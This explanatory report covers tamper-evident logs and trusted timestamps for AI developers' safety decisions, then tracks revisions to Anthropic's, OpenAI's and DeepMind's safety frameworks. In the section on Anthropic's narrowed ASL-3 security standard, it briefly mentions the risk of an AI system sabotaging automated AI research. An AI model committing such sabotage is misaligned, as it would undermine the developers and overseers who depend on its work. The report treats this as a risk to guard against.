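An outside evaluator who downloads Heron's decision log in June can read every entry but can't tell whether someone rewrote one in May. Hashes kept outside the company would let the evaluator detect such a change.

### A hash chain for the Heron log

In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash of the entry before it. The prototype by Ojewale and colleagues uses this formula:

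hᵢ = SHA-256(eᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁), with h₀ = "GENESIS"

Here eᵢ is the content of entry i, ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end, and SHA-256 is a standard hash function that produces 32 bytes. The first entry has no predecessor, so the prototype uses the fixed word "GENESIS" instead. For the six Heron entries, h₆ depends on entry 6 and h₅, h₅ depends on entry 5 and h₄, and so on back to the start. Changing any entry therefore changes h₆, because with a good hash function nobody can feasibly find two different texts with the same hash.

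The waiver in entry 4 expires on 20 May, when a full evaluation of the released model is due. Suppose the company misses the deadline, and on 21 May someone changes the expiry date to 20 June. The check can still pass if that person is thorough enough.

| What the person does | What the check finds |
|---|---|
| Changes only the date | Entry 4 fails, because its content no longer produces h₄. |
| Changes the date and recalculates h₄ | Entry 4 passes. Entry 5 fails, because it still contains the old h₄. |
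| Changes the date and recalculates h₄, h₅ and h₆ | Every entry passes. |
| Deletes entries 4, 5 and 6 | The three remaining entries pass. |

The last two rows show the weakness of a hash chain. Because the formula contains no secret, anyone who controls the only copy of the log can change an entry and recalculate every hash after it in a fraction of a second. They can also delete entries from the end.

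*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested a hash chain on simulated logs of 10,000 actions by AI agents. When the researchers edited or deleted an entry without repairing the later hashes, the chain revealed the change at nine of the ten positions tested. It missed changes to the final entry because no entry follows it. The researchers also tested forks, in which someone copies the start of a log and writes a different ending. The chain never revealed a fork, because each version was internally consistent. The researchers could detect forks only by comparing the log with hashes stored elsewhere.

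### Signatures and trusted timestamps

Digital signatures make it harder to rewrite a log, because each new version of a signed entry needs a new signature. If the chief executive's signature on entry 5 also covers h₄, anyone who changes the waiver must get the chief executive to sign again. This works only if different people control the signing keys, because a company that controls all of them can sign a whole new history.

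Auditors should get the public key for checking a log's signatures from somewhere other than the log, because a forger could supply a false signature with a matching key. The prototype in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* never accepts a key merely because it came with the signature.

A signature doesn't prove when someone signed, since the signer's own computer supplies the date. To prove the time, a company can use a trusted timestamp from an outside authority. The internet standard *RFC 3161* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) describes the usual procedure. The company sends the authority a hash of the file. The authority adds the time and a unique serial number, signs the result and returns it as a receipt. The authority never sees the file, and the receipt doesn't name the company.

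A timestamp proves that a file existed by a certain time. If xAI had timestamped its reasons for exempting coding models before it tested one, it could prove that it didn't invent them after seeing the model's score.

A timestamp on one file does not rule out the existence of others. A developer could timestamp one memo that exempts coding models and another that includes them, then produce whichever suits the score. The receipts don't name the company, so nobody can use them to count how many memos it had timestamped.

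A timestamp doesn't show when someone wrote the file either. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) notes that a file may exist for any length of time before its owner has it stamped, so a stamp is evidence only against backdating. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) explains that to prove a file is no older than a certain date, its author has to include something that nobody could have known before then. Heron's testers could copy the evaluation plan's timestamp into the start entry for run 1. This would prove that they wrote the entry after the plan, although they could still have tried the tasks in secret beforehand.

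Timestamps also depend on the authority that issues them. If someone steals the authority's signing key, nobody can trust any receipt signed with it, including old ones. Adams and colleagues suggest getting receipts from two authorities as one protection.

Haber and Stornetta wanted a system that would work even if the timestamping service was dishonest. In one of their designs, each receipt includes details of the previous one, and the service issues the receipts to different customers. To backdate a file, the service would have to insert its receipt into a sequence whose later receipts other people already hold. The remaining attack is to invent a long chain of fake receipts and hope that a suspicious customer stops checking before reaching the end.

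### Anchors outside the company

A fake chain fails if it must match a hash that the forger cannot change. Bayer and colleagues proposed printing a daily hash in a newspaper, because libraries in many places keep copies. The company Surety has used Haber and Stornetta's ideas since 1995, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020). Surety's *Our Technology* describes how the company publishes a weekly hash in *The New York Times*.

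An AI developer could send its anchors to a regulator and an outside evaluator. On 20 April, Heron's developer would send them h₄, a 32-byte hash. If someone changed the waiver on 21 May, the new entry would not produce the h₄ that the regulator received in April, and recalculating the rest of the chain would not hide the change. Anchors also reveal deletions. A regulator that holds h₆ knows that the log once had an entry with that hash, and can ask to see it.

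An anchor protects only the entries written before it. If the company anchored its log only at the end of each month, it could rewrite the April entries undetected until 30 April. Heron's log has six entries over three weeks, so the company can easily send an anchor after each one.

For larger volumes, Haber and Stornetta suggested that a company hash every document it creates, add the hashes to a daily list and timestamp the list. They thought this would work especially well for "tamper-unpredictable" documents, which nobody has a reason or the knowledge to alter until long afterwards. For example, nobody had a reason to change the Heron waiver's expiry date on 20 April, and the anchor was a month old by the time someone had a reason to.

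Anchoring is much less useful when a result is unwelcome from the start, because a tester who dislikes a score can leave it out before anyone creates a hash. To discover the omission, an auditor needs the numbered runs and the computing cluster's records.

### Building a Merkle tree by hand

To check one entry in a hash chain against the latest anchor, an auditor needs data from every later entry. This is quick with six entries but slow with millions of technical records. A Merkle tree reduces the work by combining hashes in pairs until one hash, the root, remains.

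Real hashes are too long to calculate by hand, so this example uses two-digit numbers. Suppose the six Heron entries have the hashes 12, 47, 39, 52, 21 and 76. Two hashes combine to give the last two digits of 3 × left hash + 7 × right hash.

| Entries covered | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 × 12 + 7 × 47 = 365 | 65 |
| 3 and 4 | 3 × 39 + 7 × 52 = 481 | 81 |
| 5 and 6 | 3 × 21 + 7 × 76 = 595 | 95 |
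| 1 to 4 | 3 × 65 + 7 × 81 = 762 | 62 |
| 1 to 6 (the root) | 3 × 62 + 7 × 95 = 851 | 51 |

If someone changes the waiver and the hash of entry 4 goes from 52 to 88, the hash of entries 3 and 4 becomes 33, the hash of entries 1 to 4 becomes 26, and the root becomes 43. Anyone who saved the old root, 51, can see that something has changed. With this toy rule, a forger could easily find another entry that also produces 51, but a real hash function makes that infeasible.

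An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the tree. Suppose an auditor has the root and entry 4, a waiver. The company supplies three hashes: 39 for entry 3, 65 for entries 1 and 2, and 95 for entries 5 and 6. The auditor hashes entry 4 to get 52, then combines 52 with 39 to get 81, 65 with 81 to get 62, and 62 with 95 to get 51. This matches the root, so the auditor can confirm that the waiver is in the log without reading any other entry.

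A consistency proof shows that a new version of the log contains every old entry, unchanged and in the same order. After the company added the waiver on 20 April, the log had four entries and its root was 62. A regulator who saved 62 later receives the new root, 51. The company supplies one hash, 95, and the regulator checks that 62 and 95 combine to give 51. In other cases the proof needs several hashes, but the method is the same.

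The proofs stay small because each level of the tree has about half as many hashes as the level below. A log of 1,000,000 entries has 20 levels above the entries, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. An inclusion proof therefore needs about 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes. A consistency proof needs at most one more hash, according to the formula in *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), the Certificate Transparency 2.0 specification. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) calculated that proving one entry's place in a log of 80 million might take 800 MB with a hash chain. Their tree-based prototype needed 3 KB.

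Crosby and Wallach also stressed that these proofs are useless unless someone asks for them: "If the log is never examined, then tampering cannot be detected." Their design assumes that at least one auditor is honest and that some auditor checks every root the log's owner signs. Under those conditions, the auditors will notice if the owner changes an old entry, without having to trust the owner at all.

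### How Certificate Transparency works

Certificate Transparency uses logs built on Merkle trees to monitor certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for websites. When someone visits a bank's site, the browser checks a certificate from one of these authorities confirming that the site belongs to the bank. If an authority issues such a certificate to a criminal, by mistake or otherwise, the criminal can impersonate the bank. The logs can't prevent this, but the bank can use them to discover that the certificate was issued.

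Certificate authorities submit new certificates to public logs run by several organizations. Each log's operator returns a signed receipt, which is a promise to include the certificate. Website owners, or monitoring services working for them, download the new entries and look for certificates the owners didn't request. Anyone who holds a receipt can also ask for an inclusion proof, and if the operator can't provide one, it has broken its promise.

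Browsers pressure certificate authorities to log the certificates they issue. In *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021), Andrew Ayer, who runs the monitoring service Cert Spotter, wrote that Chrome and Apple required receipts from two to five approved logs, depending on how long the certificate lasted. At least one of those logs still had to be approved when the browser checked. Firefox and Edge use Chrome's list of approved logs, according to Ayer's *CAs are issuing broken certificates again*. If an authority refused to log its certificates, they therefore wouldn't work in major browsers. DigiCert (2026), a large authority, announced that it would log even its test certificates from June 2026 because Chrome's policy required it.

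Google also checks the logs. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes near-continuous tests of whether each log is available, includes the certificates its operator promised to include, and has a consistent tree. Chrome's security engineers take turns handling problems and aim to respond within 24 hours.

AI developers face no similar pressure. A developer could join a public log voluntarily and stop when it had something embarrassing to record. A large customer or a government buyer could take on the browser's role by refusing to use a new model unless its release entry came with receipts from two outside logs.

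### A log that one wrong bit destroyed

On 30 June 2021, Cert Spotter calculated the root of the first 65,569,149 entries in the Yeti 2022 log. The result did not match the root the log had signed. Ayer traced the mismatch to a single entry, number 65,562,066. One bit of its hash had flipped before the log signed the root, probably because of a hardware error or a cosmic ray.

The operator couldn't repair the log by correcting the root, because it had already published the wrong one and a different root for the same number of entries would have contradicted it. Finding a certificate that matched the faulty hash was computationally infeasible. The operator made the log read-only, and browser makers prepared to stop relying on it. Web users didn't notice, because each certificate carried receipts from more than one log.

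Outside monitoring worked well here, since Ayer found a one-bit error among 65 million entries and reported it the next morning. But the case also shows that tamper-evident logs are fragile. An AI developer should plan how to close a damaged log and start a new one whose first entry is the old log's last valid root. The developer should also send its anchors to more than one place.

### Different histories for different readers

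Suppose that in June, Heron's developer keeps two versions of its log. It shows the regulator the original, in which the waiver expires on 20 May, and shows a newly appointed evaluator a version with the date changed to 20 June. Each version has valid hashes, signatures and proofs. The evaluator has no earlier anchor to compare its version with, so the false log looks genuine.

Certificate Transparency has the same weakness. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest log operator could show different people inconsistent views, so users have to trust each log unless another mechanism exposes the inconsistency. *SoK* (2023), a survey of transparency logs, lists being append-only and showing everyone the same information as separate requirements.

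The simplest remedy is for readers to compare the roots they have received. If the regulator and the evaluator hold different signed roots for a log of six entries, the developer has signed two histories. This works only if the two know about each other and remember to compare roots.

Witnesses do the comparison routinely. Before countersigning a new root, a witness asks for a consistency proof showing that the new root extends the last one the witness signed. The witness needs only hashes, so the log can stay confidential. Readers accept a root only if enough witnesses have countersigned it.

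If there are five witnesses and readers require four signatures on each root, two conflicting roots would need eight signatures, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both. If readers required only two signatures, the developer could have one pair of witnesses sign the true version and another pair sign the false one, and no witness would see a conflict. Readers should therefore require signatures from more than half of the witnesses.

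The witnesses also need to be independent of the developer and of each other. The EU AI Office, a state regulator, METR and a university would be reasonable choices. A rival developer would also be a good choice, because it has a strong incentive to report a conflict.

Two conflicting roots prove that something is wrong with the log, but not that anyone lied. Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* lists 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. In four cases, the log signed inconsistent roots. One operator had reused a key for a test log, another had connected test logs to live storage, and a third had botched a database recovery. An AI developer that makes a similar mistake should keep both versions and explain publicly what happened.

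### Committing to a confidential result

A developer may want to prove later what a test found without publishing the result now. It can do this with a commitment, which is a hash of the result and a random value:

c = SHA-256(r ‖ m)

Here m is the message "Heron 7c41, run 2: 171 of 300 tasks" and r is a random 32-byte value. On 14 April, the company publishes c and keeps r and m secret. When the result is no longer sensitive, it publishes r and m, and anyone can recalculate the hash. The company can't change the score to 161 in the meantime, because it would have to find another random value that produced the same c.

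Without the random value, outsiders could guess the result. Heron can complete from 0 to 300 tasks, so there are only 301 possible messages. A rival who knew the format could hash all of them in well under a second and see which matched. With a 32-byte random value, the rival would have about 10⁷⁷ possibilities to try for each score.

Merkle trees carry the same risk. The inclusion proof for the waiver contains the hash of entry 3, which records whether Heron reached the threshold. If that entry is short and follows a standard format, whoever receives the proof may be able to guess it. Each entry should therefore include its own random value.

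A random value doesn't stop a company from making many commitments and revealing only the best. The company could run the biology test five times, commit to all five scores and later reveal only the lowest, with a valid proof. It could even commit to all 301 possible scores before running the test and then claim to have predicted the result.

The developer can prevent this by putting every commitment in one numbered log and promising to reveal them all by a fixed date. Witnesses know how many entries the log has, so an auditor can ask about any the developer has not revealed. If the developer says it has lost a random value, readers should assume the result was unfavorable. A developer could still run a test without logging it, and no commitment scheme can detect that.

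### Entries that never reach the disk

A computer may confirm that it has saved an entry while the entry is still only in temporary memory. If the machine crashes before writing the entry to disk, the entry is lost. The prototype in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* issues a signed receipt for each entry, stating whether the system had finished writing the entry to disk.

On an Apple M4 Pro computer, the prototype handled 27,193 requests per second without waiting for the disk, but only about 242 when it waited. The median delay rose from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds. That would be a serious problem for a system that logs every answer a popular model gives, but nobody would notice it when an executive signs a release, so a system that logs decisions should always wait for the disk. For technical records, a developer can accept a small risk of loss and seal the records in batches. The prototype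 took 97 milliseconds to build and sign a Merkle tree of 100,000 records.

Overload can also cause gaps in a log. The certificate authority Certainly found that some or all of the expected audit entries were missing for 5,868 certificates it had issued on 1 and 2 April 2026. All but one of the certificates came from a capacity test that had overwhelmed the logging software. The company discovered the gap only during its annual audit. AI developers also run evaluations in large automated batches, so they should compare the number of log entries with the number of runs after each batch.

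Outside logs can lose data as well. Blevins (2025), in *DigiCert working to address log issues*, reported that an overloaded database had apparently lost entries from one of DigiCert's public logs, and recommended retiring the log. Operators also deliberately take old logs offline (Ayer and Valsorda, 2026, *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2*). A developer should therefore store complete copies of its log, with the proofs and receipts, in at least two places, because without the entries an anchor proves only that a log once existed.

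### Deleting personal data

Under EU data protection law, people can sometimes require a company to erase their personal data, which conflicts with keeping a log from which nobody may remove anything. The company can keep names and other personal details in a separate file and put only a commitment in the log, made by hashing those details together with a random value. When it has to erase someone's details, it deletes the file and the random value. The commitment stays, so the log's hashes still match, but nobody can work out whose name was used to make it. If the commitment were made without a random value, anyone with a staff list could hash every name until one matched.

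Bindschaedler and colleagues instead encrypt each record and make it unreadable by destroying its key. Destroying one record's key isn't enough, because the system derives it from a key for the whole batch, and anyone with the batch key can calculate it again. They don't claim that destroying keys always satisfies the law, since that depends on the country and on what the remaining data reveals.

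A company could misuse either method to destroy evidence, so it should log each deletion, with the legal reason and the approver's name, and keep the decision readable. Entry 3 can still show that an evaluator objected, and why, after the company deletes the evaluator's name. Crosby and Wallach also designed a tree that lets a company delete old records under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted no others.

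### Renewing old timestamps

The EU code requires developers to keep some documentation for ten years, and a hash function or signature method may become unsafe in that time. If someone breaks a hash function, every timestamp that relied on it comes into doubt. Haber and Stornetta contrasted this with bank transfers, which remain valid even if someone later breaks the method used to authorize them.

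The remedy is to get a new timestamp, using a stronger method, before the old method fails. The new timestamp has to cover both the file and its old receipt, so a company can renew a timestamp only if it still has the file. Haber and Stornetta's 1991 paper proposed stamping only the old receipt, which Bayer and colleagues corrected a year later. Once someone can find two files with the same old hash, the old receipt fits both, and a new timestamp on the receipt alone doesn't show which file was the original.

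### Whether to use a blockchain

A blockchain is a public record that many computers maintain, so that no single organization can rewrite it. Bindschaedler and colleagues anchored their logs by storing the root of each batch on a blockchain. The whole system added about 48 microseconds to a typical record, and each record took 512 bytes.

The cost of anchoring depends heavily on the blockchain. With one anchor for every 100 records, they estimated that anchoring 100,000 records would cost $6,885 on Ethereum but $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. These figures assume particular fees and an Ethereum price of $2,500. At the same rates, anchoring each of the six Heron entries separately would cost about $41 on Ethereum or just over one cent on the cheaper network, so cost is not a strong argument against using a blockchain for a decision log.

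Private blockchains, run by a chosen group of organizations, have other drawbacks. They need several computers, and users have to wait for the group to agree on each new block, according to *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026).

The best argument for a public blockchain is that, unlike a timestamping authority or a transparency log, it doesn't require the parties to a dispute to agree beforehand on whom to trust. The anchor also survives if the company or its witnesses close down. Bindschaedler and colleagues concede that a transparency log or a timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler where the parties have already agreed on an auditor. They compared the trust each option requires but ran no experiments comparing blockchain anchoring with alternatives such as trusted timestamps.

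Even with a blockchain, readers and the developer have to agree in advance on which account the developer will use, or the developer could anchor two histories from two accounts. Someone also has to watch for late or missing anchors. The blockchain holds only hashes, so the developer can still refuse to show the entries.

AI developers already have regulators, evaluators and auditors who could act as witnesses. If a developer had five independent witnesses and needed signatures from four, a blockchain would add little. It would mainly serve as an extra anchor for readers who trust none of those witnesses, such as a foreign government that suspects the developer and its home regulator of colluding.

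## Publishing a change to a safety policy

Hashes and witnesses can prove that a safety framework changed, but readers also need to know what changed, why, and who agreed to it. Developers usually explain this in a changelog and sometimes publish a redline. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a useful example because it has had nine versions in less than three years, and the company has kept the old ones online.

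### Nine versions of Anthropic's policy

The table combines the changelog in version 3.4 with the list of versions on Anthropic's website. Version 3.4 was current when Anthropic last updated that page, on 2 December 2026.

| Version | Effective date | Redline on the website | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Not applicable | First version |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | No | More flexible testing; a new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
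| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | No | A new weapons threshold; the AI research threshold split in two |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Yes | Fewer insiders covered by a security standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | No | Complete rewrite |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Yes | Clearer wording of the AI research threshold |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Yes | More power over external reviews for the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Yes | Revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
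| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Yes | Revised AI research threshold; fewer staff see unredacted risk reports |

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose each change, and the board approves it after consulting the trust. This has been the rule since at least version 2.2. Under that version, Anthropic also had to publish the new text before any change took effect. Since version 3.0, it has been allowed to publish the text on the same day. The company could now weaken a rule in the morning and release a model under the new rule that afternoon. The changelog entry for version 3.0 doesn't mention the later deadline, because it lists no individual changes and refers readers to a blog post.

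The history also omits the date each version was approved, giving only the date it took effect, so outsiders can't tell how long a change was in preparation. Anthropic promises to keep past versions of its safety roadmap available, but it makes no such promise for the policy. It promises only to keep the current version on its website, and keeps older ones there voluntarily.

### What a changelog can leave out

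Readers have to trust a changelog, because its author chooses what to include. But anyone with the old and new versions of the policy can check a redline by running the same comparison. Readers can also make their own redline in a few minutes if the company has kept the old version.

A developer's account of a policy change can be accurate and still mislead someone who reads it quickly. In the changelog for version 2.0 of its safety policy, Anthropic listed the removal of a commitment under a heading that begins with the word "Clarified". The commitment was to protect models under its basic security standard against two kinds of attack, including distillation (training a new model on the outputs of an existing one). Anthropic disclosed the removal and gave a reason in the text below, but a reader who skimmed the headings would have missed it.

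Anthropic published two descriptions of the changes in version 2.1 of its safety policy, and they don't match. The policy then grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with higher numbers for stricter safeguards. Anthropic had committed to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. In the policy's changelog, Anthropic states that it dropped this commitment because the requirement added unnecessary complexity. In a shorter note on its website, Anthropic mentions a new commitment to reconsider its thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards, but doesn't mention dropping the earlier one.

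This caused a dispute two months later, when Anthropic released its first model under ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused the company of abandoning an early promise. The publication later clarified that the version page did not highlight the change but linked to a redline that discussed it. Defenders of Anthropic replied that the policy already contained thresholds for ASL-4. It did, but version 2.2 left the details of the ASL-4 safeguards to a future update. One more sentence in the website note would have made much of this argument unnecessary.

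Changelogs can leave out small edits that still affect how a policy works. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy required "separate internal reviewers" to comment on each draft risk report, the company's regular assessment of the dangers of its models. By version 3.4, Anthropic had to "solicit comprehensive internal feedback", all of which could come from the authors' close colleagues. The changelog for version 3.1 mentions a change to how Anthropic uses internal feedback, but no entry mentions who gives it. Anthropic published redlines for all four updates after version 3.0, so a reader can find out which one removed the word "separate".

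A changelog may also leave the direction of a change unclear, so readers need both the old and new texts. Anthropic wrote that version 3.3 revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Under version 3.0, a model reached this threshold if it could significantly help a capable team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Under the current text, the model must be able to substitute for scarce, world-class experts, which sounds harder to meet. But the weapon now only has to be capable of damage comparable to that of COVID-19, which is easier to meet.

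Changelogs are still worth having, because a redline shows what changed but not why. For example, Anthropic used to share unredacted risk reports with all staff who had regular security clearance, but under version 3.4 it has to share them with at least 200 employees. The changelog gives both rules and the reason for the change, which is that some material is too sensitive to share with everyone who has that clearance in a growing company. Anthropic also lists recent policy changes near the start of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, so that readers see which rules have changed before they read the conclusions.

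### A security standard narrowed just before its first use

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 14 May 2025. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it deployed under ASL-3, as it explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The ASL-3 Security Standard is meant to stop most attackers from stealing a model's weights, and version 2.2 changed which Anthropic employees counted among those attackers.

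Before version 2.2, the standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an employee working for a foreign intelligence service. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, whom Anthropic defined as people who have lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The main text still listed "internal employees" among the attackers covered, while the exclusion and the definition were in a footnote.

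Anthropic called this a minor revision and gave a reason for each of the two dangers the standard addressed. For weapons, it was mainly worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way around them) than through theft. The few employees capable of stealing the weights would not add much to that risk. For automated AI research, the danger was sabotage by the AI system itself, which doesn't require anyone to steal it.

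Critics replied that the change might not be minor, because outsiders did not know how many employees could request access or which systems "process model weights". They also objected to the timing, because a company that lowers a standard days before it must comply looks as though it would otherwise have failed.

The public record doesn't show whether Anthropic would have failed. Anthropic's reasons explain why these insiders might not matter much, but not why it reached that conclusion in May 2025. It could explain the timing with an internal record showing when someone first proposed the change and how well its controls on insiders were working at the time. If the proposal came before any sign of trouble, the criticism of the timing would be much weaker.

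Critics also called the change "quiet", which is only partly fair. Anthropic gave it little publicity, but published the new text, a redline, a changelog entry and its reasons, so anyone who checked the page could find the change. A company that publishes this much is easier to criticize than one that replaces a file without comment, as Meta did. People comparing developers should credit the disclosure even if they dislike the change.

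### OpenAI's disputed list of changes

OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2025, when it published the second version of its Preparedness Framework. In the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI had promised to test both its base models and fine-tuned versions, which are given extra training for a particular purpose. It planned to fine-tune models for specific kinds of misuse and remove their safeguards, to find out how much harm a malicious user could do with them.

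The 2025 version instead tells testers to match the access that attackers are likely to have. It gives fine-tuning as an example for cases where OpenAI plans to release the model's weights. OpenAI no longer promises to run this test on models that stay on its servers.

OpenAI included a list of changes with the new version. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out on X that the list omitted the change to fine-tuned models. He accused OpenAI of quietly reducing its safety commitments.

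OpenAI had been open about other changes that were likely to attract criticism. It announced that it would handle the risk of AI persuasion outside the framework, and that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This makes it less likely that the company was trying to hide every weakened promise. Whoever wrote the changelog may have regarded the fine-tuning edit as a technical detail, but readers can't check that judgement from the changelog alone.

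The narrower test is defensible because attackers can't freely retrain a model whose weights they don't have. But attackers might steal the weights, and at the time OpenAI let customers fine-tune some of its models through its own service. The new text partly addresses fine-tuning by listing its introduction as a change that can require a new assessment. OpenAI could have made this case in two sentences in its list of changes.

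Google DeepMind has explained revisions to its Frontier Safety Framework mainly through blog posts. It published the framework in May 2024 and introduced new versions in February and September 2025, each with a post describing the main changes. The September post, for example, announced a new threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. Such posts are useful introductions, but they tend to focus on what a company has added, so someone looking for weakened or deleted promises has to compare the full texts.

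### Why a redline fails after a complete rewrite

Anthropic did not publish a redline for version 3.0. A redline would not have helped much, because it would have marked nearly all the old text as deleted and nearly all the new text as inserted. Version 2.2 had seven numbered sections, organized around safety levels, while version 3.0 has four, on industry-wide recommendations, the safety roadmap, risk reports and governance.

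Some of those marks would have been false alarms. The promise not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns has the same wording in both versions, but it moved to a different section, and comparison software often shows a move as a deletion and an insertion. A promise that had actually been removed would have been hard to spot among hundreds of crossed-out sentences.

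*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis by GovAI, says the most important change in the rewrite was to the commitment to pause. That commitment dated from the first version of the policy, and version 3.0 replaced it with narrower promises that depend on what competitors do.

Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem. The total risk from AI depends on every developer, so if one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone".

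Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken promises many people relied on when making important decisions. For example, people may have taken jobs at Anthropic or publicly supported it because they believed it would pause.

A footnote in version 2.2 partly supports both sides. Anthropic warned there that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. Careful readers could therefore see that the promise was conditional. But the footnote described a response to a particular rival's behavior, whereas version 3.0 changed the rule in advance. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which one company paused while others went ahead, "has not yet arisen".

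Better records could have shown the people who relied on the old policy exactly which promises Anthropic had removed, without making them compare two long documents. The records would not have settled whether Anthropic was right to change the policy.

### A table of commitments

After a complete rewrite, a company can replace the redline with a table of commitments. The company first numbers every promise in the old policy and gives each one a row. After listing them all, it looks for each promise's equivalent in the new policy and marks the promise as kept, weakened, strengthened or removed. The old policy determines the number of rows, so omitting a deleted promise would leave a visible gap. New promises go at the end.

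These three rows compare versions 2.2 and 3.0 of Anthropic's policy:

| Commitment | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing training | If a model in training is at least as capable as one that needs the ASL-3 Security Standard, pause until the standard is in place. | Delay development as needed if Anthropic has a clear lead but can't make a strong case for safety, or if all its leading competitors have strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. | Weakened |
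| Informing the US government | Notify a relevant government body if a model needs stronger protection than ASL-2. | No equivalent | Removed |
| Reports by staff that the company has broken the policy | Staff can report anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who regularly updates the board on substantial cases. | Staff can choose who receives the report, including an executive who doesn't answer to that officer. The board gets quarterly updates on all reports. | Strengthened |

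Both versions of Anthropic's policy commit the company to an outside review, about once a year, of whether it followed the policy's main procedures.

The last column still requires judgement, so the table should quote or closely paraphrase both texts and let readers disagree. "Weakened" is accurate in the first row because Anthropic now has to delay development in fewer situations. Anthropic might object to the word because it believes that a unilateral pause could make the world less safe, but that is an argument for the change and doesn't make the promise any stronger. In version 3.1 the company added that it remains free to pause in other circumstances, but it did not promise to do so.

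A table like this would also have caught OpenAI's omission, because "Test fine-tuned versions of models" would have had its own row and the author would have had to write something in the next column. Companies have an interest in marking their own changes generously, so it would be better if an outside reviewer checked the table before publication. If a company publishes no table, outsiders who have the old text can make one.

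### Smaller changes in Anthropic's safety roadmap

Anthropic changes its Frontier Safety Roadmap more often than its safety policy and records those changes in more detail. Between April and October 2026, it listed 12 dated updates to the roadmap. It keeps the old wording of each goal, with its target date and outcome, in *Previous goals* (2026).

In one update, on 5 May 2026, Anthropic postponed a deadline in its study of how it could work under extreme security, for example on computer networks cut off from the outside world. It had promised to list the components it would need, with a first estimate of costs and timelines, by 15 May. It moved the date to 30 September, explaining that it wanted to use the staff and resources for broader security improvements first. It had also come to doubt that isolated networks would be practical within the next year or two.

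Anthropic has said it will try not to make a goal less ambitious just because it can't achieve it. Outsiders can't verify that the stated reason was the real one, but they can see that Anthropic announced the delay ten days before the deadline. They can also check whether it met the new deadline. In October, the company reported that it had made the list of controls but had not focused on physical security, which was also part of the wider project.

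In another update, on 29 July, Anthropic noted that the roadmap had mistakenly given the new deadline as 15 September instead of 30 September. Without the note, someone who compared copies of the page from early July and August would have found a safety deadline postponed by two weeks with no explanation. The 5 May update had already given the date as 30 September, which supports Anthropic's account that 15 September was an error.

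A third update shows why the old wording is useful. Anthropic publishes a "constitution", a document describing how its Claude models should behave. It had promised to update the public version within 90 days of relevant internal changes. On 10 July it "clarified" that the 90 days would start when it deployed a model trained on the new text. If the company changed its internal version on 1 January and deployed such a model on 1 July, the old wording would require it to publish the change by 1 April, and the new wording by 29 September. The new rule allows a longer delay, so it is more than a clarification. It may still be more sensible, because a draft matters less to the public before any deployed model has been trained on it.

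On 19 October, Anthropic retired the goal that contained this promise, although it plans to keep the 90-day rule. The goal's target date had been 1 October. The company reported that it had tested its arguments about Claude's alignment less extensively than intended. It had also stopped routinely checking samples of its training data against the constitution, because these checks found nothing that its existing reviews had missed. These admissions are useful, but the label "retired" makes it hard to tell whether Anthropic considers the goal met. It would be clearer to label each part as met, partly met or missed, and to say separately whether the company is still pursuing it.

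The updates also don't include the names of those who approved them. The policy requires board approval for changes to the policy itself but does not specify who may move a deadline or retire a goal in the roadmap.

### A procedure for publishing changes

A developer can combine the best of these practices in one procedure:

1. Give each version a permanent web address and keep it there. By December 2026, Anthropic's policy page linked to PDFs on a different web domain from the one it had used earlier in the year. When a company moves its files, it should make the old addresses redirect to the new ones.
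2. Keep every old version online, and give any edited file a new version number, even if the edit only corrects a typing error.
3. Publish a hash of each file and send it to outside witnesses, as with the decision log.
4. Publish a full redline. After a complete rewrite, add a table of commitments.
5. Give the reason for each change of substance, and state plainly whether it weakens or strengthens the policy.
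6. Name the person or body that proposed the change and the one that approved it.
7. Give separate dates for approval, publication and effect.
8. List any release or test that the change could affect in the next few months.

The approval date shows what the company knew when it decided. Under the EU code, the period for giving regulators access also starts on that date. The publication date shows when outsiders could first object, and the effective date determines which version of the policy applies to a given release.

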